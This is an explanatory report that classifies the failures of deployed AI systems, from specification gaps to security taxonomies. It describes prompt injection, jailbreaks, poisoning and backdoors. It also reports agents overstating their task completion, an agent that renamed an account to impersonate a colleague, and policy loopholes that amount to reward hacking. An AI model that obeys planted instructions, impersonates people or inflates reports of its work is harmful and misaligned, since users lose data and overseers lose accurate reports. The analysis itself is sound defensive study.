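# How Deployed AI Systems Fail Their Users: Classes of Failure and Where Each Arises Between Request and Result

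## What counts as a failure, and the path from a request to its effects

A deployed AI system is a product that contains an AI model, today usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, including commands for other software. The system also includes the model's instructions, the data sources it can consult, the tools it can use and the permissions on them, the chat window or screen people use, and any human checks. The operator is the organisation that sets up the system and offers it to others, and the user is the person who asks the system for something. A bank with a chatbot on its website is an operator even if another company, the developer, trained the model.

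Deployed AI systems repeatedly invent facts, obey instructions in hostile text, do more than anyone asked, or continue when they should stop and bring in a person. These failures matter more when a system can act as well as talk. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, defines a tool as a program that the assistant can call for a specific task, such as retrieving a web page. Some tool calls, such as those that send an email or delete a file, are hard or impossible to reverse.

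An agent is an AI system that uses tools over several steps to pursue a goal a user has given it. Its trace is the step-by-step record of its messages, tool calls and results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as an alternating sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂ and so on, where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action, and o is the result the agent observes. The state is only partly observable, so a trace is good evidence of what an agent did but weaker evidence of why.

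### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computers had terms for describing failures long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three of them. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

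*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in an agent in everyday use, describes one that shows the whole chain from fault to error to failure. A logging bug saved a web server's error page into a cache. The model received the error text instead of news and wrote an industry analysis about a "platform crisis" that had never happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system then sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest. The bug is the fault, the error page in the cache and then in the model's input is the error, and the false digest is the failure.

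Because a fault is an "adjudged or hypothesized" cause, an investigator could just as well blame the model's tendency to write up whatever it receives, and repair that instead of the logger. The choice depends partly on what the investigator could fix.

Many faults lie dormant for years, and many errors never reach a user because the system overwrites them or never needs that part of its state. Avižienis and colleagues point out that the chain also repeats inside a system, where one component's failure becomes a fault for any component that relies on it, just as the bad cache became a fault for the model. Wang and colleagues apply the three terms to agents and note a complication. In ordinary software, an integrity check can confirm that a stored item is undamaged, which is enough for many purposes. But an agent's memory can hold an undamaged item that is still false, because its correctness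 depends on its source and meaning. An integrity check would have found nothing wrong with the cached error page.

It is easy to confuse the cause of a failure, its failure mode, and the harm it does. The failure mode is the recurring way in which a service goes wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives* calls the mode in the digest case "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into coherent, fitting but false output. In the older vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, it is a content failure (the information is wrong, as opposed to late) and an unsignalled one (nothing warns the user). If the same logging bug had produced a blank page and an apology, the failure mode would have been different.

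Any harm comes later still, and depends on what the reader does. A reader might delete the digest, or might spend a day moving files off a platform that was working. Avižienis and colleagues grade severity by comparing the harm with the benefit of correct service. A failure is minor when the two are of similar size and catastrophic when the harm is larger by orders of magnitude. A false statement about a film's release date can therefore be minor and one about a drug dose catastrophic, even if both have the same failure mode.

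### Failure by whose standard

Calling something a failure requires some idea of what should have happened. Avižienis and colleagues deliberately define failure against what a system is for rather than against its written specification. A service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. They concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

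With AI systems at least four standards are in play, and different people set them.

The developer's written specification is the most public standard. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it publishes such a document partly because it helps people tell whether a behaviour "is a bug or a feature". The specification is a limited standard because it covers only the model, while the product also includes memory, monitoring and other layers. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet it. The specification changes too. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, so the same answer could in principle pass under one edition and fail under the next.

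An operator's rules can also fail to match what the operator wants. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a shop policy that allows a customer to exchange an item only for a different version of the same product. An agent that follows this policy refuses a customer who wants to exchange a chair that arrived broken for an identical one, even though the shop would want to allow it. The paper calls such behaviour "compliant but wrong".

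The user's stated request is a third standard, and the user's unstated expectations are a fourth. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files, which meets the stated request but not the unstated expectations. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models names both operators and users as the people Claude should benefit. It calls users' unstated expectations "background desiderata", which an online *Glossary* of the document explains as implicit standards that a response should meet even though the user might never mention them.

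OpenAI ranks the sources of a model's instructions to resolve conflicts between them. Fixed "root" rules come first, then OpenAI's system-level rules, then the developer (the customer who builds a product on the model, roughly the operator), then the user, then overridable guidelines. Quoted text and tool output have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. The ranking determines whose instructions the model should follow, but not whether users got what they had a right to expect, especially since OpenAI notes that users may not know the operator's instructions exist and may have different goals from the operator.

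A customer service case shows how much the standards can differ. τ-bench tests agents that serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task gives the customer a goal and the agent a set of policy rules, and the agent succeeds if the company's database ends in a predetermined state. In a later version of the test, a distressed customer wanted to move a basic economy flight by two days. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the expected response was a refusal. But the policy also lets every passenger change cabin. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, found that it could upgrade the ticket first, at extra cost to the customer, and then move the flight, which the policy allows in the higher cabins.

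The benchmark scored this as a failure. The solution gave the customer what they asked for and followed the letter of the airline's rules, but it went against the rules' purpose. Anthropic judged it both ways. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* praises the solution as "insightful (and legitimate)", but concedes that in other contexts such a manoeuvre could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or a score in a way its makers did not intend. The system card, the technical report that accompanies the model, treats the same behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. It also describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

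When Anthropic's testers reworded the policy to rule out any path to a changed flight, the behaviour stopped, so the wording seems to be at least partly at fault. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of τ-bench, reports that even after revisions the original still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without one fixed right answer. Comparing databases gives an unambiguous score, but that score may not match what a customer or an airline would call failure.

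A failure is behaviour of a deployed system that departs from what its user wanted or was entitled to expect. This is the most useful standard for someone affected by the system. Entitlement both narrows and widens the definition. A customer who is refused a refund they have no right to has not suffered a failure, but one whose address the system gives away has, even if they never thought to ask for it to stay private. Many studies use narrower standards, such as a database state or a reference answer, and their failure rates measure departures from those standards.

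### Seven points of divergence

An AI system's behaviour can diverge from what the user wants at several points between the request and its effects. Dividing the path into seven such points makes it easier to compare the many published schemes for classifying failures, because each can be mapped onto the same path. The division is a reading aid, not a standard, and someone else could reasonably use five or ten points.

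An invented online lamp shop has a refund assistant on its website. The assistant can look up orders, issue refunds through a payment tool, and pass a chat to staff. A customer, Dana, bought two lamps at £40 each. One arrived cracked, and she wants £40 back and to keep the other lamp. In each version below, one thing goes wrong and everything else works.

1. *The request* can leave out what the user wants. Dana types "my lamps arrived broken, refund please". The assistant refunds the whole order and sends her a label for posting both lamps back.
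2. *The operator's standing instructions* can be mistaken or incomplete. The shop gives customers 30 days from delivery to claim, but whoever wrote the assistant's instructions put "30 days from purchase". Dana's parcel took five weeks to arrive, so the assistant turns her down, exactly as instructed.
3. *Material read in* means whatever the system takes in as it works: documents, web pages, tool results, memories of earlier conversations. The order database returns an old record with a sale price of £25, and Dana gets £25.
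4. *Interpretation and plan* is what the system makes of all this and the steps it settles on. Dana has asked clearly for money back on one lamp and the record is right, but the assistant arranges a replacement.
5. *Action through tools* can go wrong even when the plan is sound. The assistant means to refund £40 and sends the payment tool the figure 4.00.
6. *The answer or report* is what the user hears. The £40 refund goes through, and the assistant tells Dana she will have the money tomorrow. Nothing in the shop's documents supports this, and her bank takes a week.
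7. *Checking, stopping, handing over and undoing* is whatever should catch trouble or limit it. Dana's card has expired and the payment tool rejects the refund. Staff could pay her another way, but the assistant repeats the same call until the chat times out, and nobody at the shop hears about it.

In five of the seven versions Dana ends up without her £40, and from her side of the chat she would struggle to tell a badly worded instruction from a stale record. Researchers with full traces face a milder form of the same problem. Wang and colleagues traced 44 failed runs that all fitted one published label, "incorrect verification", to five different kinds of origin, including invented facts, misread results and a handoff that had garbled the task. A language model did the labelling and they report no agreement figures from human annotators, so the exact split may well change. It still seems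 safe to say that one label can cover several origins, since different faults in the refund example leave Dana without her money.

The four best-known classes of failure fall at different places on the path:

- Hallucination, content stated as fact that neither the available sources nor the world supports, reaches the user in the answer or report, though the invention may have entered earlier, in the plan.
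- Adversarial inputs, which someone makes in order to cause behaviour that the user or operator does not want, arrive in the request or in material read in; in prompt injection, the system takes text it reads as an instruction.
- Scope creep, action beyond the task or authority the user gave, takes effect through tools, even where the plan had already gone too far.
- A missing fallback belongs to the last point: the system cannot proceed properly, yet it fails to decline, ask, hand over, stop or undo.

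Published schemes fit the path, though not exactly. Wang and colleagues divide an agent's work into eight phases. The first, which fixes the goal, permissions and budget, covers both the request and the standing instructions. Deliberation matches interpretation and plan, execution matches action through tools, and the phase in which an agent takes in results matches material read in. Verification and recovery both belong to the point that covers checking, stopping, handing over and undoing. Termination and handoff falls partly under that point and partly under the answer. The last phase, audit and governance, matches no point on the path because it includes reviewing traces and incidents and updating policy. Wang and colleagues stress that the phases are roles, not an order of events. The same is true of the seven points, because an agent may read, plan and act dozens of times before it answers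 anyone.

OpenAI's division of risks fits the path less well. Its category of misaligned goals includes both the emptied desktop, which arises when the system interprets the request, and malicious instructions on a website, which enter through material the system reads. Another category, harm from following a user's instructions, has no place on the path if the user wanted exactly that result.

A real run can also diverge at more than one point. Wang and colleagues describe a trace from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory. It then sent a different colleague its question, addressed to Alex, and for the remaining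 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied.

The agent's plan went wrong first, then it took two wrong actions, one of them entirely outside the task, and nothing afterward made it stop and check whom it had written to. Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the decision to rename the account. Only two of the run's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and restoring the agent's own state would not have reversed the renaming.

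## Classifications built by reasoning

Several well-known classifications of AI failure come from reasoning about what has to go right for a system to do what people want and where that might fail, mostly without counting cases first. Each classifies something different, so a single mishap at the invented lamp shop can have a different label in each.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind divided the technical problems of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification concerns whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions. Robustness concerns whether the system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. Assurance concerns whether its operators can analyse and understand it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same division.

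The scheme distinguishes three versions of a system's specification. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical, complete description of what the designer wants, which is for the mug to arrive within a certain time without it or anything else breaking. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is the robot's observed behaviour in use.

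The gap between ideal and design arises because designers usually have to write down a simplified stand-in for what they want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe one result, specification gaming, in which behaviour satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. *The governance misspecification problem*, which applies the idea to law, retells an example in which OpenAI researchers wanted an AI system to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for scoring points. The boat drove in tight circles collecting power-ups, crashed into other boats and occasionally caught fire.

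A tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants failed less visibly. According to Rudner and Toner, it learned from the résumés of people Amazon had already hired, so it favoured similar applicants and gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers took several months to discover this.

A system can also depart from a sound design. DeepMind (2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained with a correct specification keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An ordinary programming bug would fall into the same gap, between the design and revealed specifications.

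People affected by a system notice the remaining gap, between ideal and revealed, and *The governance misspecification problem* defines misspecification by it. The other two gaps can cancel each other out, so this one is not always their sum. For example, when the lamp shop's instructions wrongly gave customers 30 days from purchase, an assistant that overlooked that line and paid Dana would have departed from the design but matched the ideal.

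This definition of misspecification is very broad. A self-driving car that drives safely in sunshine but crashes in snow has a robustness problem. Its designer did not intend it to crash, so its revealed specification differs from the ideal one, and it counts as misspecified as well. The scheme also measures everything against the designer's wishes. Rudner and Toner point out that a well-specified system can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. If the lamp shop had deliberately built an assistant that wore customers down until they gave up, the revealed specification would match the ideal one, but Dana would still be missing money she was entitled to.

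Applying the scheme to products built on language models requires broadening its terms somewhat. Rudner and Toner use "specification" for the objective that guides a model's training. The lamp shop did not train a model and only wrote instructions for someone else's, so those instructions have to count as part of the design.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which covers agents that write software, adds two things that the three specifications leave out, the world the software will run in and the tests that check it. A "model gap" opens when the builders' assumptions about that world are wrong or incomplete. An "evaluation gap" exists when the tests accept a program that violates its stated requirements. The paper also includes hallucination, which it treats as work based on a fabricated requirement or a fabricated assumption about the world.

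### The gulfs between a person and a system

All of these gaps concern how people build and check a system. The person using it faces different difficulties, which the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986). His example is a bath. The bather cares about the temperature and the total flow, but the taps control the amounts of hot and cold water. The bather has to cross a "gulf of execution" to get from what they want to the right movements of the taps, and a "gulf of evaluation" to work out from the running water whether the result is right. The second is harder to cross when hot and cold come out of separate spouts.

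Norman's own refrigerator had both problems. It had one dial marked "freezer" and another marked "fresh food", but each affected both compartments, probably because there was only one thermostat. The instructions also told the owner to wait 24 hours for the temperature to settle, by which time the owner could easily forget the last adjustment.

To cross the gulf of execution, a person forms an intention, plans a sequence of actions and carries it out using the system's controls. To cross the gulf of evaluation, the person perceives the system's state, interprets it and compares it with the goal. Designers can narrow either gulf by changing the system, as the makers of mixer taps did.

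With a language model, a user can type a request instead of translating it into operations. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that this narrows the gulf of execution, but that the user must still know what to ask for. The paper uses "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that would get a good result. In its example, a user types "Write a toast for Taylor" and leaves out that Taylor is a best friend, is retiring and plays golf.

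They divide this gulf into three gaps. In the capability gap, the user cannot say how to do the task, much as people struggle to explain how to make a sandwich without making one. In the instruction gap, the user knows what they want but does not find words that get the model to do it. In the intentionality gap, the user has no clear idea what a good result would contain, so they cannot judge the one they get.

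Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish the intentionality gap from the similar gulf of evaluation. The gulf of evaluation comes from unclear feedback, so a better display can narrow it but does little for a user who never worked out what they wanted. Such a user may also settle on the first draft and make only small changes to it, because people tend to fixate on early solutions.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) found both kinds of difficulty in a small group of users. Three participants struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions, which left important decisions to the agent. Five hesitated to correct a single step because they could not predict what else the correction would change.

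Unlike a tap, an agent reports on its own work, which makes evaluation harder. In tests for *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), agents claimed to have completed their tasks 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than the official evaluators passed them. A user who has only the agent's report can easily miss the difference. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that many users of one commercial agent did not notice its errors.

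*SPEAR* (2026), a set of design principles for agents, recommends reports that users can compare with their original request. After booking a flight, for example, an agent would report the price and that the plane lands 30 minutes after the user's deadline. It would also help with execution by offering a button for finding an earlier flight.

An old objection to this way of thinking is that users may have no fixed intention for a system to miss. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) recounts the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's argument that plans do not determine what people do. People draw on a plan and depart from it as circumstances unfold. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* makes the related point that people often discover what they want from software only by using it. The objection applies equally to the ideal specification, which presupposes that the designer has complete wishes to describe.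 It is strongest for open-ended work such as writing a toast and weak in Dana's case, because she wanted her £40 before she opened the chat.

### Systems that do not do their job

A user can state a request perfectly and still get nothing useful because the product cannot do what its seller advertised. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this possibility. Debates about bias, misuse or explanation tend to assume that the system works. A product that does not work has much less benefit to weigh against its costs, and the paper concludes that such a product does not belong on the market.

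They admit that "working" is hard to define. Fitness for the intended use will not do, because some intended uses are impossible. Living up to the vendor's claims will not do either, since the vendor may have set the bar too low, and meeting everyone's expectations takes in most of AI ethics. So they approach the question from the other side and list ways of not working, in four groups:

- Impossible tasks. Some have no sound basis at all, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others lack the necessary data: predictive policing would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen, and Raji and colleagues argue that such records will never exist.
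- Engineering failures, which cover poor design, poor implementation and missing safety features. The team behind Idaho's formula for disability assistance had to discard two-thirds of its records as faulty and built the formula on the rest. A smoke alarm from Nest let users silence it with a wave, and some other movements could silence it by accident.
- Failures after deployment, through changed conditions, deliberate attack or uses the designers did not expect. In one year, police in Las Vegas used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches.
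- Communication failures, where a seller overstates what a product can do or sells it for a purpose it cannot reliably serve. ScaleFactor advertised AI that could replace accountants, while according to former employees dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

This scheme combines reasoning with evidence from incidents. Raji and colleagues began with a public repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm, and tagged them repeatedly until the categories stopped changing. They do not report how many incidents fall into each category, and they chose their illustrations afterwards from the press and academic literature. Because the collection contains only failures, it cannot show what share of deployed systems fail. The claim that many do not work therefore rests on the number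 and seriousness of the examples.

Part of the argument is dated, because models have become far more capable since 2022, when Raji and colleagues could treat fears of highly capable AI as extremely premature. But a stronger model does not settle whether a particular product does the job its seller describes. For example, an accurate assistant sold as a substitute for a lawyer could still be a communication failure.

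### Three labels for one refund

Take the version of Dana's story in which her vague request leads the assistant to refund both lamps and ask for both back.

Under Ortega and Maini's division this is a specification problem, in the gap between ideal and design. The shop wants to refund damaged goods, and nobody told the assistant to ask which items were damaged. (If the instructions did include that step and the assistant skipped it, the gap would be between design and revealed. Dana cannot tell which from the chat.)

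This failure is an instruction gap in Subramonyam and colleagues' classification, because Dana knows what she wants but has not put it into words. It fits "missing safety features" in Raji and colleagues' list, because the assistant moves money without first showing the customer what it is about to do, though someone else might reasonably choose "unanticipated interactions".

The labels are compatible, and each suggests a different repair. The shop could probably have prevented the failure by rewriting its instructions, replacing the empty text box with a list of items to tick, or adding a confirmation step.

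Some failures fit one scheme but not another. When the shop's instructions say "30 days from purchase" and the assistant turns Dana down, the failure is again a gap between ideal and design in Ortega and Maini's division. Norman's gulfs don't cover it, because Dana said what she wanted and understood the refusal.

### How many kinds of error there are

Published lists of language-model errors typically have between 8 and 20 categories. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, explain why such a number is easy to misread. They separate four things that error analysis tends to run together:

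1. Failure events are the individual errors somebody observed.
2. Taxonomy categories are the labels researchers chose for grouping those events.
3. Latent failure modes are the underlying clusters that the categories approximate. Nobody can observe them directly.
4. Interventions are the fixes, such as giving a model a calculator or a source of documents.

Suppose the lamp shop collects a year of wrong refunds. One analyst files them all under "wrong amount". Another separates refunds based on an old price from refunds with a misplaced decimal point. The second analyst counts two kinds of failure instead of one because they divided the same events more finely. Neither analyst can show that their categories match the latent modes, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how closely published categories match them. Fixes divide the failures in yet another way, since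 a check against what the customer's card was charged would catch both kinds of wrong amount.

The choice of resolution also affects the paper's mathematics. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that, within one field of use, the number of named modes found after *T* failures is at most *A* + σ ln *T*, up to some ceiling, where ln is the natural logarithm and σ governs how fast new modes turn up. They estimate σ by setting *A* to zero and dividing the number of categories by ln *T*. ErrorAtlas, a large collection, sorts about 10,000 or more failures into 17 categories. Dividing 17 by ln 10,000 gives a σ of about 1.85, the value they use for planning.

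If ErrorAtlas had split every category in two, σ would be about 3.7 for the same failures, and the forecasts would change. If the bound is close to the true curve, finding five more modes takes e^(5/σ) times as many failures, which is about 15 times as many when σ is 1.85 and about 4 times when it is 3.7. Arbuzov and colleagues call their figure a single-point calibration and propose a better test, which is to take samples of different sizes from one deployment and count the modes in each.

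Even when software classifies failures, researchers must still choose the basis for grouping them, and different choices can sort the same failures into different modes. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use software that converts each wrong output into a list of numbers and groups the cases whose numbers are close. They note that numbers based on the question alone tend to group failures by topic, so they add a description of the error to make the groups reflect how the model failed.

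### Coverage and evidence

The main advantage of a reasoned scheme is that it can cover failures nobody has seen yet. Arbuzov and colleagues prove that if an open-ended field keeps producing failures that existing fixes do not cover, no finite set of fixes can cover every failure mode. This follows almost directly from the premise, and it concerns the worst case, since the uncovered failures might be very rare. But it shows why a list compiled from past cases can miss later failures. Their more hopeful result applies to a single deployment with fixed tasks, users, data and rules, like the lamp shop's assistant. They assume that the list of failure modes there is finite or nearly so, but have not tested this on agents.

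A division from 2018 still fits a refund assistant because a gap between what someone wanted and what they built can exist in any technology. Norman's gulfs have lasted even longer, though Subramonyam and colleagues had to add one once people could type what they wanted. These classifications apply so widely because their classes are broad. Almost any failure counts as a departure from somebody's intentions, so putting it in that class does little to show how to fix it.

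Reasoning alone also cannot show which classes occur, or whether people can apply them to real events. Finding out requires applying the scheme to actual cases. In one attempt, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, CSET's annotators applied Ortega and Maini's three categories to about 100 incidents. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and a peer review followed. The annotators labeled 45 incidents as specification, 35 as robustness and 16 as assurance, and found the cause unknown or unclear in 22. The figures add up to more than 100 because an incident could have several labels.

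To make the scheme usable, CSET widened the definition of specification from the designer's intentions to those of the "designer, operator, etc." The overlap is expected because the categories do not exclude each other. The unclear cases may be due more to limited information than to the scheme, since in 44 incidents the annotators could not establish whether harm had occurred or only nearly occurred. The most common applications were decision support, self-driving and recommendation, so the proportions are a poor guide to today's assistants. Assurance may have ranked last because operators rarely lose the ability to monitor a system, or because the reports behind the incidents rarely describe monitoring.

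## Security teams' lists and the entry points of adversarial inputs

Classifications built by reasoning mostly compare a system's behaviour with what its designer or user wanted. Security teams start from an attacker, someone who wants the system to misbehave and can supply some of its input. Much of their evidence comes from red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

### Kinds of adversarial input

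Adversarial inputs predate chatbots. In one kind, a small change to an input makes a model misread it. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) calls this a perturbation attack. In one of its examples, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray and the model's reading changes from normal to abnormal.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker contaminates the training data to change how the finished model behaves. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe researchers who added malicious records, at a rate of 8%, to the training data for a model that sets doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dose changed by about 75% for half the patients. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which leaves a model working normally except when its input contains a trigger. One street-sign model read stop signs as speed limits only when they carried a particular sticker.

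Attacks on language models can consist of ordinary sentences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies these attacks by who carries them out. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's user. In one type, a jailbreak, the user tries to get around restrictions on what the model will produce. The user might tell the model to play a character with no scruples, or write the request in Morse code, which the model can read but its safety training may not have covered. In another type, direct prompt injection, the user adds instructions that compete with more trusted ones, such as the operator's.

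In indirect prompt injection, a third-party attacker plants instructions in something the system will read, and the user is often the victim.

In a direct injection at the invented lamp shop, a customer might type that he is the manager and that the refund limit no longer applies. In an indirect injection, someone might post a lamp review containing an instruction for AI assistants to send the customer's address to a certain website, and the assistant might read the review while answering Dana and follow the instruction. The supposed manager gets what he wanted, so that failure harms the shop rather than him. Dana loses her privacy, and her chat may look normal. Most of what follows concerns indirect injection because it harms the person using the system.

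### Why injection is possible

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the conversation and any documents as one run of text, so anyone who can supply data can also try to supply instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

They compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. A website asks for a name, the attacker types a database command instead, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never runs that text as a command.

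Language models have no equally firm separation. Developers can label which text came from whom and train a model to give some sources more weight. OpenAI does this with a ranking of instructions that gives tool output no authority of its own. Training makes the model more likely to apply the ranking correctly each time, but doesn't guarantee it.

A model also cannot ignore every instruction in a document. A coding agent that reads a project's setup guide is supposed to follow the steps in it, and the lamp shop's assistant should follow the returns policy it looks up. It is difficult for a model to tell these instructions from a hostile one in the same file.

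### Where hostile text gets in

Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish attackers by what they control: the training data, the model itself, the queries it receives, or the resources it reads while working. Agents read many more kinds of resource than chatbots did, so there are now at least six entry points:

- *The request.* Anyone who can use the system can try a jailbreak or a direct injection.
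- *Retrieved pages and documents.* For an agent in a web browser, Anthropic counts every page, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible carrier. An attacker can put the text in a part of the page that people do not see, or plant a short instruction that sends the agent to a second page for the rest.
- *Tool descriptions.* An agent learns what a tool does from a description in plain language, often written by another company. A hostile description can redirect the agent even if the tool's code is harmless.
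- *Memory.* If an agent stores hostile text as a memory, the text can return in later conversations. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, demonstrate this with an email assistant that can write to its own memory. The attack arrives as commands inside an otherwise ordinary email.
- *Images on screen.* Some agents operate a computer by looking at its display. An attacker can show them text too small for a person to notice.
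- *Messages from other agents.* Where agents share out work, one that an attacker has compromised can pass instructions to the rest.

All of these except poisoned training data count as material read in on the path from a request to its effects. A poisoning attack is over before anyone makes a request, so it has no place on the path and becomes visible only when the model misinterprets something.

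The entry point also differs from the place where the damage happens. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without any action by the user. The hostile text entered through material the assistant read and did its damage through the assistant's access to files. An operator could stop such an attack by keeping the text from reaching the assistant or by limiting the assistant's file access.

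### Microsoft's lists, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft has published three lists of failure modes, and their evidence changed along with the technology.

The 2019 list, by Siva Kumar and colleagues, has 17 entries. Eleven are intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system. The other six are unintentional failures, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", for instance because nobody tested it in realistic conditions. Seven of the 11 attacks involve no unauthorised access in the traditional sense, because the attacker only sends well-chosen queries or supplies bad data. Software developers and lawyers who tried the list found this so unfamiliar that they kept translating its entries into older attacks such as data theft.

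The division is by cause, so the same failure mode can fall on either side. A driving system may miss a stop sign because someone tampered with the sign or because the wind blew it over. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an argument that defenders should worry more about the sign blowing over than about tampering.

The April 2025 list covers agents and has 27 entries. Microsoft built it from interviews with outside developers, discussions with its own research and product teams, and its experience of testing agents. Bryan and colleagues sort the failures into those that harm security, meaning the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, and those that harm safety, meaning the safety of users and society. They also separate failures that are new with agents from those that already existed in other AI systems. Sixteen entries concern security and 11 concern safety, and 10 of the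 27 are new. Hallucination and misinterpreted instructions are among the existing safety failures. Bryan and colleagues thought indirect injection, which Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection, was potentially the most significant failure, partly because it can lead to so many of the others.

Some entries, such as "incorrect permissions" and "insufficient isolation", are faults rather than failure modes in the strict sense. Including them suits engineers who are looking for things to repair, but it means the number of entries doesn't equal the number of failures.

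Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, describes the 2025 list as largely forward-looking. It adds seven modes after 12 months of red teaming against deployed agents:

1. *Agentic supply chain compromise*: a component from elsewhere, such as a plugin or a prompt template, brings in hostile instructions written in ordinary language.
2. *Goal hijacking*: instructions that look like part of the task change the agent's final goal, without the attacker taking over the whole agent.
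3. *Inter-agent trust escalation*: a compromised agent gives a false identity or exaggerates its permissions, and the agent coordinating the work does not check.
4. *Computer-use visual attack*: content on the screen looks innocuous to people but carries instructions for the agent.
5. *Session context contamination*: material introduced early in a long session biases later steps, though no single step sets off a safety control.
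6. *MCP and plugin abuse*: the attacker exploits the rules by which agents connect to tools, chiefly the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now the usual standard. One hostile server might override the behaviour of trusted ones.
7. *Capability or architecture disclosure*: the agent reveals its tools, the structure of its instructions or how its memory works, which helps an attacker plan the next step.

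These headings overlap. A poisoned tool description belongs under the sixth by definition, and also under the first if it came from a public plugin registry. The headings also describe different parts of an attack. A visual attack is a way in, goal hijacking is a result, and disclosure is often only preparation. A single successful attack on an agent could fall under four or five headings.

Some of the evidence for the additions comes from real attacks. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, appeared in January 2026, and its marketplace soon contained 336 malicious plugins. Some posed as trading bots and stole passwords and similar credentials.

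### The NIST and OWASP lists

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers only attacks and leaves out failures that need no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. It classifies each attack by the type of system, the stage at which it happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, rather than assigning it a single place. The possible goals are to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information, or enable misuse that its owner has tried to prevent.

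Attackers can use indirect injection for at least the first three goals. Planted text can make a model do a slow task before it answers, summarise a source wrongly, or forward the user's emails to the attacker. A scheme with several dimensions can record these attacks without a new category for every combination, but it is harder to use as a checklist and does not rank anything.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that ranks security risks in "top 10" lists, which many companies use as a baseline for security. It keeps one list for applications built on language models, revised in August 2026, and one for agents, from December 2025. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order of the first list, and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines the entries in the second.

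| | Language-model applications (2026) | Agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
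| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
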